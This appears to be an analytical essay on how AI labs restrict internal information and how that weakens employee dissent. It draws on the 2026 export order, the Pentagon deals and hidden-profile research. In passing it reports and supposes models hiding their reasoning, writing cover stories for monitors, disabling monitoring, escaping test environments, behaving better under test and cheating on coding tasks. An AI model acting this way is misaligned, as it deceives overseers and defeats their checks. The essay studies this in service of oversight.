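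### The US order that reached Anthropic's foreign staff

The US government imposed an access rule on Anthropic on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to export or transfer Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

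Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters reporting in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Neither concern was about anything an Anthropic employee had done. The order applied to employees because US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country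 as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

#### What staff lost, and for how long

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Its foreign employees also lost access, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. They could still use Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) does not make clear whether American employees could keep using the two suspended models internally.

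Public descriptions of the order concern access to the models, so foreign employees may still have been able to read test reports or take part in meetings about them, but they could no longer test claims on the models themselves. This mattered during the dispute because Anthropic was arguing that the reported technique exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. A foreign researcher who doubted this could test the other models but not Fable 5.

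The restriction on Mythos 5 lasted two weeks for these employees. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from needing a licence to use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the rules for Fable 5 unchanged until 30 June, when the government lifted controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. For four days, foreign employees could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This looks more like a side effect of negotiating over each product separately than a judgment about how dangerous those employees were.

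Nobody has published the number of employees affected. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the labs' engineers. That doesn't follow, since many foreign-born engineers have become US citizens. Permanent residents may also have been exempt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* describes a green card as a legal exemption, though Anthropic wouldn't confirm individual cases. Anthropic's summary of the order refers to "any foreign national" and doesn't mention an exception for green card holders.

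Employees also had trouble learning the reason for the order. According to NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*, which relays New York Times reporting, management's explanation changed several times, and one employee asked in an internal message, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Some staff first heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security vulnerability.

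Executives may have changed their explanation because they were learning the reasons themselves, rather than to hide the truth. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the problem. Staff can therefore lack information because the government has withheld it from the whole company, and in that case relaxing the company's own compartments would not help.

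#### How a state rule differs from a company rule

A need-to-know rule grants access based on a person's work, while the June order restricted it based on nationality. Under need-to-know, a British researcher who tests Fable 5 for dangerous abilities would get access to the model, and an American office manager would not. If the researcher had no green card, the June order barred them but not the office manager.

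Company rules and export law also handle exceptions differently. A manager at OpenAI or Anthropic can decide the same day that someone needs to join a project. Under export law, the company must apply to the government separately for each foreign employee. Officials assess the person's résumé for the risk that the technology will reach people who should not have it, according to Just Security. The employee cannot have access to the controlled work until officials decide. A company that ignored Lutnick's order would have faced financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), whereas breaking its own access rule may lead to a leak.

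According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the directive came in a private "is-informed" letter, a type the Commerce Department does not publish. Foreign staff, to whom the rule applied because of their nationality, therefore had to rely on their employer's description of it.

People can, however, challenge a government rule in court. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its legal powers. Mayer Brown considers the government's legal theory novel. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had also advised companies that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export if it transfers no technology or source code. An OpenAI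 employee shut out of a tent has no obvious equivalent legal challenge, because a private company may generally decide which employees see its secrets.

Government rules can also become permanent company rules. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models at all US labs, but dropped this from an executive order in June after the industry objected. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have ended, but the government could impose the same controls on a future model at any lab.

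Just Security recommends that labs adopt technology control plans, which specify who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence and semiconductor companies have used such plans for decades. Most employees would need only basic checks. People who test unreleased models for weapons-related abilities would face closer scrutiny of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move model weights would face the closest scrutiny. Labs would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

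This is far less strict than a ban on foreigners, but it could still remove qualified people from important safety work. Under separate US rules on weapons technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests that labs may have to exclude some employees from tests that try to get weapons-related answers from a model. Those tests help a company decide whether the model is too dangerous to release. A Chinese researcher with the right expertise might then have to accept colleagues' conclusions without seeing the evidence.

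### Anthropic's planned stock-market listing

When the June order came, Anthropic was planning to list its shares later in the year, and NDTV reports that employees asked whether the dispute would affect those plans. A listing gives a company another reason to keep information from its staff, because US law restricts people from trading on important nonpublic information or passing it to others who trade. The more employees who know about an unannounced deal or release, the more people the company has to stop from trading before the news is public.

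A company worried about insider trading would restrict information that investors could trade on, such as the expected loss of a major customer, rather than the training recipes that competitors would value. That includes deals, financial results and launch dates, which matter a great deal in strategic debate but are barely covered in Anthropic's published security plan. A company with a stock listing would not have to keep this information from its employees, because it could tell them all and forbid them to trade for a period.

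NDTV and DW reports on Anthropic's planned listing describe no change in what the company tells its staff. The listing gives Anthropic a motive to share less with employees, but that motive alone doesn't show that it has done so.

### DeepSeek and the less documented labs

DeepSeek reportedly makes employees surrender their passports and no longer lets them travel freely outside China, according to The Decoder. The Chinese government has also reportedly advised AI professionals to avoid the United States and allied countries unless a trip is essential. These rules restrict where people can take their knowledge, but they aren't evidence of how much colleagues may tell one another. A company could use such rules as a substitute for compartments, because it has less reason to limit what each employee learns if employees can't leave with its secrets. Whether DeepSeek reasons this way is unknown.

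The reporting on OpenAI's lockdown and on the June order does not cover internal rules at Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence group, xAI or Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded. Any claim that they copied OpenAI would be a guess. The Ding case gives only a partial view of Google because it concerns events up to 2023 in a part of the company far from DeepMind's model research.

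### Rules on methods, and rules on everything else

OpenAI's tents restrict information by project, whereas Anthropic's published plan restricts it by type of asset. The choice affects what an ordinary employee can find out. Restricting a whole project hides its method, test results and release plan from employees outside it, unless someone decides to share them. If a company instead classifies training techniques and weights as sensitive, test results remain open unless someone classifies those too. On paper, then, Anthropic's approach protects what a thief most wants while leaving employees more information to debate.

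The rules may be less clear-cut in practice. OpenAI shared some information about what Strawberry was for while keeping the method secret. Anthropic's list of protected information is also open-ended, since it gives training techniques only as examples of what its permissions cover. In its Risk Reports, which are published periodic assessments of catastrophic risk, Anthropic redacts sensitive details about training methods and partner organisations but intends to publish its reasoning about the models' abilities and overall risk. This suggests it regards many findings about capabilities as safe to share, even with outsiders.

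Neither the insiders' accounts of OpenAI nor Anthropic's security plans show a formal rule limiting access to information about deals and leaders' plans. Executives can still choose not to tell staff about them.

| Kind of information | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Open only to people read in on the project (insiders, 2025) | Clearance levels and permissions for each role (company plan, 2024) |
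| Model weights | Offline systems, with internet access denied by default (insiders, 2025) | Temporary access, with a stated reason and a colleague's approval (company plan, 2024) |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Probably inside the project's tent, though OpenAI shared some information about Strawberry | No specific rule in the 2024 plan; published Risk Reports cover capabilities, with redactions |
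| Commercial and government deals | No formal rule established | No formal rule established for staff; some partner details redacted from published Risk Reports |
| Leaders' plans | No formal rule established | No formal rule established |

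## How much do employees know before major decisions are made?

The labs' access rules alone don't show how much an employee knows when executives make a decision. The one numerical estimate is an informal guess by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post that he drafted and Anders edited, Shlegeris says he thinks working inside a frontier AI company is about as informative as owning a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead.

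### The crystal ball

Shlegeris compares getting the private information that staff normally get at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic with learning today everything he would otherwise know some months from now. He estimates that the two would be equally useful to someone trying to make AI go well if the head start were 2.5 months.

The crystal ball comparison takes Shlegeris's own knowledge as its baseline. He talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time and hears industry rumours, so most outsiders would need a stronger crystal ball to match an employee. He says his guess is similar to the median view of the company staff he has asked, but he did no formal survey and writes that he isn't very sure of the number.

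Shlegeris also guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive. If months of information added up evenly, the chief executive would be less than five months ahead of Shlegeris, and the employee less than 2.5 months behind the chief executive. Shlegeris doesn't make this calculation himself, and he warns that a month is not a fixed unit, because more happens in a month when AI progress speeds up. An average also doesn't show which facts an employee is missing. An employee who knows nine-tenths of what the chief executive knows may still not know that the company will sign a military contract tomorrow.

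According to Buck Shlegeris and Anders, the most valuable thing insiders know is how their company trains current models to behave, what goes wrong and how the company responds. They rank early news of what models can do second, and secrets about algorithms and architecture last. Compartments mainly guard those technical secrets, so if this ranking is right, an employee without access to them can still be well placed to argue about safety. Shlegeris makes a few exceptions, including how reasoning models are trained, which he wishes he knew more about.

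Some employees Shlegeris knows moderately revised their views on the risk of misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) after learning how their company trains models and handles problems. Others told him the private information made little difference to their views.

Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the short term, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Anthropic published test results for Mythos about a month after it began using the model internally, though it had no plans to release the model at the time. But the pressure to release would weaken if one company pulled well ahead, for instance because its AI was speeding up its research. That company could keep its best models for internal use and sell products that reveal little about the underlying model, and gossip might stop too. Outsiders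 would then know least when the company was making its most important decisions, and the public might get a say only after those decisions had become irreversible.

He is writing about outsiders, but much of this also applies to employees outside a restricted project, who learn about it partly from gossip and product launches. Regulation could increase disclosure. Buck and Anders mention California's SB 53, which requires companies to report to the state's emergency office every three months on risks from models they use internally. But those reports go to the state, and employees would still depend on the company to share them.

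### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It kept o1 secret for about ten months, by Shlegeris's count. An early version of o1, called Q*, already existed in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Shlegeris counts from then until o1's release in September 2024. Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months between a new capability and its announcement fits GPT-4 but is slightly too short for o1.

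The public waited seven months for GPT-4, but OpenAI's staff may have been using the model for most of that time. We don't know when ordinary employees first saw it, so we can't treat GPT-4 as a secret that OpenAI kept from its own people, or say whether access rules, discretion or anything else limited what they knew.

There is better evidence that OpenAI kept o1 from its staff, because the project, then called Strawberry, had an information tent around it. If Strawberry was the project OpenAI showed at its July 2024 all-hands meeting, an employee who first heard of it there learned about it at least eight months after the people who built it and about two months before the public. That two-month lead is close to Shlegeris's average of 2.5 months, although one case can't confirm it.

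Access rules clearly kept most staff from knowing how o1 worked. Whether they also deprived OpenAI of a useful argument is less clear. Neither Reuters nor Shlegeris describes a dispute among staff in those months over whether to build o1. Perhaps nobody objected, or the argument stayed among those with access, or people who would have objected knew too little to do so. Buck and Anders count the method among a handful of algorithmic advances that mattered for safety.

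Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about this kind of training. This is hearsay, but if it's true, the case for hiding the method from OpenAI's own staff was rather weak, because the company thought its competitors already had it.

### OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use AI models on its classified networks for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that can decide to strike without direct human oversight. *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart* (Frenkel, Metz and Barnes) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, had been negotiating the $200 million contract for weeks. He then contacted OpenAI as an alternative (Fortune, 2026).

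Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff about the talks on the evening of Thursday 26 February, in a memo that Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) quotes at length. He told them OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits and would see whether it could reach a deal that fit its principles. Some meetings had already taken place over "the past couple of days", and he promised more with the safety teams the next day, "before we decide what to do". He also promised an all-hands meeting as soon as possible, but didn't promise other staff a hearing before the decision.

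The all-hands meeting took place on Friday afternoon, just after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Altman told employees that an agreement was emerging, and he announced it on X a few hours later, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). Most staff thus had about a day's notice from Altman that OpenAI was seeking a deal and a few hours' notice of its likely terms, which left almost no time to consult them.

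At the Friday briefing, Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety controls, would not force a model to do something it refused to do, and was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract. Leaders also told staff that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for them.

But the briefing could not show how much the contract's wording mattered. On Saturday OpenAI published some of that wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. The ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applied only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but didn't mention data that the government buys from companies, such as phone location records. An employee who had heard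 only that the red lines would be in the contract could not have spotted either problem.

OpenAI staff argued openly about the company's Pentagon deal once they could read the terms. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he didn't think the deal was worth it. He also called the internal discussion "overwhelming" and said he was proud to work where people could speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who works on safety, asked for independent legal counsel to analyse the contract's revised language, according to Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*. These employees were evidently able to object, but earlier they had lacked the time and the contract's text.

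Altman took questions publicly on X over the weekend (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*), and on Monday 2 March OpenAI announced new terms. These prohibit intentional surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought data, and require a new agreement before intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency can use OpenAI's services. A lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI called the terms a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that they did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Some staff still wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with employees.

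OpenAI's critics included customers and outside lawyers as well as its own staff, so it's impossible to say how much employees contributed to the change in the surveillance terms. Still, a weekend of argument over the published text was enough to improve them. OpenAI might have got the same improvement by showing employees the draft and waiting until Monday to sign.

At another all-hands meeting on Tuesday, Altman called rushing the deal out a "mistake", according to Gold. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* reports that Altman also told employees "You don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military strikes were good or bad. He was describing the limits of OpenAI's influence over the military, not forbidding staff to question the company's contracts.

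Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior employee who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned within about a week. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security but thought the limits on surveillance and lethal weapons deserved more deliberation, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Her complaint was about how OpenAI made the decision. She called the matter "a governance concern first and foremost" and objected that OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense*.

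OpenAI's staff were uninformed mainly because the talks moved so fast, and executives chose that pace. The Friday deadline applied to Anthropic, not OpenAI, and Altman later wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed". None of these accounts describes a restricted group of employees who were allowed to know about the talks.

### Google's deal with the Pentagon

Google had much more time. Axios had already reported in February that the Pentagon wanted the "all lawful purposes" terms from Google too, and some Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On 27 April hundreds of the company's AI researchers wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse classified military work and describing the negotiations as "ongoing", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). By the next day Google had signed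 a deal. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's main models, said he had woken up to a "worst-case version" of what employees had feared, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous DeepMind researcher said that many other staff still hadn't heard about Google's military contract, and that the company had never clearly told employees it was negotiating the contract or had signed it. Management circulated a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships that didn't explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Some employees didn't know about their colleagues' protest letter either. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, said the main response to workers' concerns had been to encourage them to trust leaders to sign good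 contracts, according to The Next Web.

The secret was poorly kept. Another DeepMind scientist, Alex Turner, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Employees could learn that Google was negotiating from the news or from the right colleagues, but not from the company. Google's leaders had weeks to inform everyone and apparently decided not to, so executive discretion explains the lack of notice better than the speed of the deal or a rule restricting access.

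Google had also made it harder for employees to inform one another. In 2018 staff protests led the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google then closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Closing these channels can leave employees as uninformed as compartmentalization would, even though it doesn't classify any information.

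The protest did not change Google's position this time. Management told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military. Legal experts who spoke to Nolan thought the terms were weaker than OpenAI's, partly because Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

OpenAI's employees knew more than Google's, but other differences may also explain why only OpenAI changed its contract. OpenAI faced customer boycotts and far more publicity, while Google could point out that several competitors had already accepted similar terms. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that workers had lost much of their influence since 2018, and some blamed layoffs and automation. Google might have kept the same terms even if every employee had read them first.

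### Open strategy talk at Anthropic

Anthropic has restricted knowledge of its training improvements since 2023, yet its staff seem to hear a great deal about strategy. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks. He uses a three- or four-page document to cover topics such as models, products, competitors and geopolitics. He explains what he and Anthropic's other leaders are thinking, then takes questions. A large fraction of the 2,500 employees attend, in person or online.

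Amodei also writes in his own Slack channel, often in reply to questions or to worries that employees raise in internal surveys. He says he avoids corporate language and can be "entirely unfiltered" with people he trusts. He wouldn't call these posts essays, although *Dario's big leak* (Heath, 2026) describes "long missives to employees". Staff regularly get the chief executive's reasoning in writing and can reply to it.

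Anthropic's head of growth said he encourages colleagues to "argue with Dario", according to Digital Today, which relays Business Insider reporting. Every employee, including Dario Amodei, has a Slack space called a notebook for posting what they are thinking about and working on. Colleagues can read one another's notebooks, including those in the research organisation. Someone outside a project can therefore come across an idea without knowing whom to ask, which strict compartments would prevent.

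This is good evidence that a lab can restrict technical secrets without hiding its strategy. Amodei doesn't avoid contentious deals in his notes to staff. An earlier note, from the summer of 2025, was about seeking investment from the Middle East.

The main accounts of this openness come from Anthropic's chief executive and its head of growth, who have reason to describe it favourably. Amodei chooses what to cover in his fortnightly talk, which may come after a decision has been made. When he wrote to staff in detail about the Pentagon dispute on Friday 27 February, negotiations had already broken down. Openness could not do much for staff during the US order in June either, because Anthropic's leaders were short of information themselves.

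### The essay that leaked

Amodei's February essay about the Pentagon leaked to The Information, a technology news site, in early March. In it he dismissed OpenAI's approach to its deal as "safety theater" and called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He also called OpenAI's employees "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). People who had broadly sympathised with Anthropic criticised him, pointing out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's red lines.

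On Thursday 5 March, Amodei apologised for the essay's tone. He said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". The leak came at a bad time for Anthropic. The Pentagon had just formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its models, and Amodei was trying to sound conciliatory. He said Anthropic had had productive conversations with the department, but Michael denied there was any active negotiation.

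A chief executive who writes frankly to 2,500 people has to consider how the text would look to a competitor, a journalist or a government official. Employees see less of his reasoning if he cuts everything that might embarrass the company, and most see none of it if he writes to a smaller group instead. A leader who has just had to apologise in public will be more tempted to do either.

The insults seem to have caused most of the damage. Amodei apologised for his tone, not for explaining to staff why the talks had failed, which they needed to know to judge his decision. He could have given them the same account of the disputed terms without calling anyone gullible, and a leak would then have hurt much less.

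Leaks like this also appear to be rare. Heath could find only two of Amodei's notes to staff that had become public, this one and the one about Middle Eastern investors. At the earlier illustrative leak rate of 0.2% a year per person, a note with 2,500 readers would have a better than 99% chance of leaking within a year. Amodei writes to staff often, so many more notes would have leaked at that rate. Anthropic's employees have been far more discreet than the illustrative rate implies, at least with journalists. Heath's count would not include notes passed to a competitor.

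### The argument over unreleased models

The debates at Anthropic and OpenAI that Mills reported in November 2026 are the best evidence that staff can know enough to argue about a decision before it is made. Unlike the argument over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, these debates took place while the companies were still holding the models back. Some insiders thought researchers would find a way to control the models, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

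They also seem to have had some of the relevant facts. Sources told Mills that in tests, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This finding bears directly on whether a company can rely on its monitoring. The models' abilities were also not secret in the way GPT-4's had been. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

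Some employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were. If they are right, staff who run the tests can understand the danger better than leaders who read summaries, which is the reverse of the knowledge gap Shlegeris describes. The executives would probably dispute this. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. It isn't clear whether employees' arguments led to that delay.

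More than two dozen sources is a small number compared with the workforce. Anthropic alone had 2,500 employees in February, and some of Mills's sources worked at neither company. The sources may have come mostly from teams that test or train the models. Access rules evidently didn't stop this debate, but a typical engineer or salesperson may have known much less about the tests than these sources did.

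The gap between unreleased and public models had also become large by then, roughly as Shlegeris expected would happen if a leading company felt less pressure to release. If companies begin to reserve their best models for internal use, staff outside the relevant projects may have to learn about a model through colleagues, internal reports and whatever access the company gives them, instead of from its launch.

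Reporters learn about internal arguments from people involved in them, so the known cases overrepresent companies and subjects where employees knew enough to disagree. If a lab showed its worst test results to only 30 people and none of them objected, reporters would have no dispute to cover. From outside, that lab would look the same as one where every employee had read the results and agreed with the decision.

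## How does missing information weaken dissent?

Missing information can weaken dissent in four ways. Employees may not notice that there is anything to dispute. If they object, someone better informed can tell them they lack the facts. People who hold related facts may have no way of finding one another. The few who know the facts are easy to identify, and so easy to blame if something leaks.

### Employees may not notice a problem

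Google staff who had never heard of the company's Pentagon contract could not oppose it. Missing information is harder to notice when employees know about a decision and have read a reassuring report on it.

In *NASA Cultures*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2006) uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for overseeing it, even when nobody intends it to. She describes how this happened at NASA before it lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

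On shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets had eroded, which the design did not allow. Engineers examined the damage and calculated that the seals could tolerate even more, so the flights continued. As more shuttles returned safely, people came to see the erosion as normal. NASA held a four-level review before each launch to challenge the engineers' view of the risks. But top administrators relied on the project engineers for analysis, and the internal safety staff could not run their own tests. Both groups received the engineers' conclusion that the erosion was acceptable, and the review approved it.

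An AI lab could make the same mistake. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in one test run out of 200. The testing team finds a plausible cause, changes the model's instructions and reports that the model now behaves as expected. A reviewer who gets only the report has no reason to ask about that run. If the next model does the same thing, the team has a precedent for clearing it.

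Vaughan's explanation doesn't require a need-to-know rule, so abolishing a lab's compartments would not guarantee that anyone noticed such a problem. Compartments do remove one safeguard, because they stop curious engineers on other teams from reading the original data. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's earlier book, describes how knowledge at NASA was scattered among silos and how a tendency toward secrecy inside them made this worse.

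Executives may not realise what they are missing. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title phrase to mean employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of their argument, warns that top managers may interpret silence as consensus and success. Both papers concern people who know of a problem and keep quiet. Compartmentalization adds a second group, people who would speak up if they knew. To the chief executive, both groups look the same as employees who agree.

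### Objectors lack the facts

When an employee who hasn't seen restricted results objects to a decision, an executive can reply that anyone who had seen them would agree with it. Sometimes that is true. But the executive can say it whether the results are reassuring or alarming, so the employee learns almost nothing about the model from the reply and has no way to check it.

Morrison and Milliken argue that managers often assume employees oppose a change because it threatens them personally or because they don't understand it, rather than because it might be bad for the organisation. In a lab with strict access rules, the assumption that employees don't understand the change will often be correct, because the company has withheld information about it. A manager can then cite that lack of understanding as a reason to disregard their objections.

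The argument on the night before Challenger's launch shows how much the burden of proof matters. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the O-ring seals. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Challenger lifted off at 36°F and disintegrated 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

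NASA normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe. On the night before the Challenger launch, Vaughan writes, managers insisted on quantitative data and asked the engineers to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers couldn't, partly because nobody had carefully analysed the history of earlier flights. When objectors have to prove that a launch is dangerous, missing data becomes a reason to go ahead instead of a reason to wait.

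Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger later testified that they had been expected to prove it was unsafe. Those engineers had worked on the shuttle's boosters. A researcher outside an AI lab's compartment who raised concerns about a model would face the same demand without access to the model's test results, and might not know which results to ask for.

Secrecy may also make the case against a dissenter sound stronger than it is. In *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey argue that information can gain value from being secret, as well as being kept secret because it is valuable. They add that organisations with ingrained cultures of secrecy keep more secret than they need to. If they are right, "I've seen things you haven't" may carry weight in an argument even when those things are unremarkable. Many of their examples come from a state intelligence agency and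 professional services firms, so for AI labs this is a plausible hypothesis rather than a finding. Costas and Grey also don't think secrecy is inherently wrong, since a hospital should keep its patients' records secret even though it shouldn't conceal malpractice.

Compartmentalization weakens conditional objections more than absolute ones. An engineer who believes that no AI company should work on weapons can object to a Pentagon contract without reading it, but one who would accept the work under strict limits needs to know what the limits are. As a result, executives may hear mostly from the employees least open to compromise.

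### People with related facts cannot find one another

Suppose three teams at an AI lab must judge whether a new model is ready for release. Each team knows the same four facts in its favour: the model outperforms its competitors, costs less to run than the previous model, pleases early customers and refuses nearly all dangerous requests in standard tests.

Each team also knows two facts that the others don't. The security team knows that the model once escaped its test environment and that the monitoring software missed it. The evaluation team knows that the model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test, and that its written reasoning sometimes leaves out what it did. The training team knows that the model learned to cheat on some coding tasks, and that a fix that worked on a smaller version failed on this one.

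If every fact counts equally, the teams reach these verdicts:

| Who decides | Facts for release | Facts against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | 4 | 2 | Approve |
| Evaluation team | 4 | 2 | Approve |
| Training team | 4 | 2 | Approve |
| All three with their facts pooled | 4 | 6 | Reject |

The teams all know the same four facts in favour, so pooling their information adds no new ones, but it triples the number of facts against. Counting facts also understates the problem, because a fact known to only one team can undermine something everyone believes. For example, if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good score on the standard tests is much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

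A vote would not reveal any of this, since all three teams would vote for release. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* uses the example of a criminal trial. Three people all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating one. Each would vote guilty, and combining their votes would produce the same verdict even if confident votes counted for more, although together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. A staff survey that asked only whether a model was ready would fail in the same way. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* suggests that a group's only chance of reaching the right decision is to exchange all the raw arguments.

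#### What groups do with scattered facts

In what psychologists call a hidden profile, group members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each holds alone. In the classic experiment, Stasser and Titus asked 228 psychology students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president (*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, 1985).

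Candidate A had eight positive traits, four neutral and four negative. Candidates B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. In 18 groups, every student read every trait. In the other 39, each student read all four of A's negative traits but only two of his positive ones, and each of the eight went to only one member, so the group as a whole still had the complete profile. Stasser and Titus warned the students that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

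Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with scattered information that reached a decision, 18% did.

Discussion often made students' choices worse. In the groups whose information favoured B, 61% of students preferred B before they talked and 75% did afterwards. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to bring out the missing facts, so they gave some groups information that split their members between B and C. Only 12% of those groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups that leaned towards B, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

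Seven groups with scattered information did choose A, and in each of them at least two members had preferred him from the start. None of the groups that began with one supporter of A, or none, chose him. The number of groups is small, but the result suggests that a lone objector needs an ally as well as a good argument. Compartments make allies harder to find, because an engineer worried about one project can't ask around to learn who has seen something similar on another.

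Stasser and Titus give two reasons why discussion fails. A fact four people know has four chances of coming up, while a fact only one person knows has one. People also tend to remember and mention whatever supports the option they already prefer. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the first pattern again when groups of three chose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on facts everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

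The result has held up across many studies. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups with facts scattered among their members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. That figure is probably an odds ratio. If it compared percentages, at most one group in eight could succeed on average with scattered facts, and Stasser and Titus's groups did better than that on a hard task.

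Paying people to get the answer right doesn't solve the problem. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which all members had the same preferences and a financial incentive to choose well, but the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

In the release example, the security team sees four facts for release and its own two against, so it must hear at least three of the other teams' four adverse facts before the case against release looks stronger. If each of those four facts independently has a 30% chance of coming up in discussion, the security team hears enough of them only about 8% of the time. If the chance is 80%, it hears enough about 82% of the time. If access rules keep the other teams from mentioning those facts at all, the security team never hears enough to see the case against release as stronger.

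### The few who know are easy to identify

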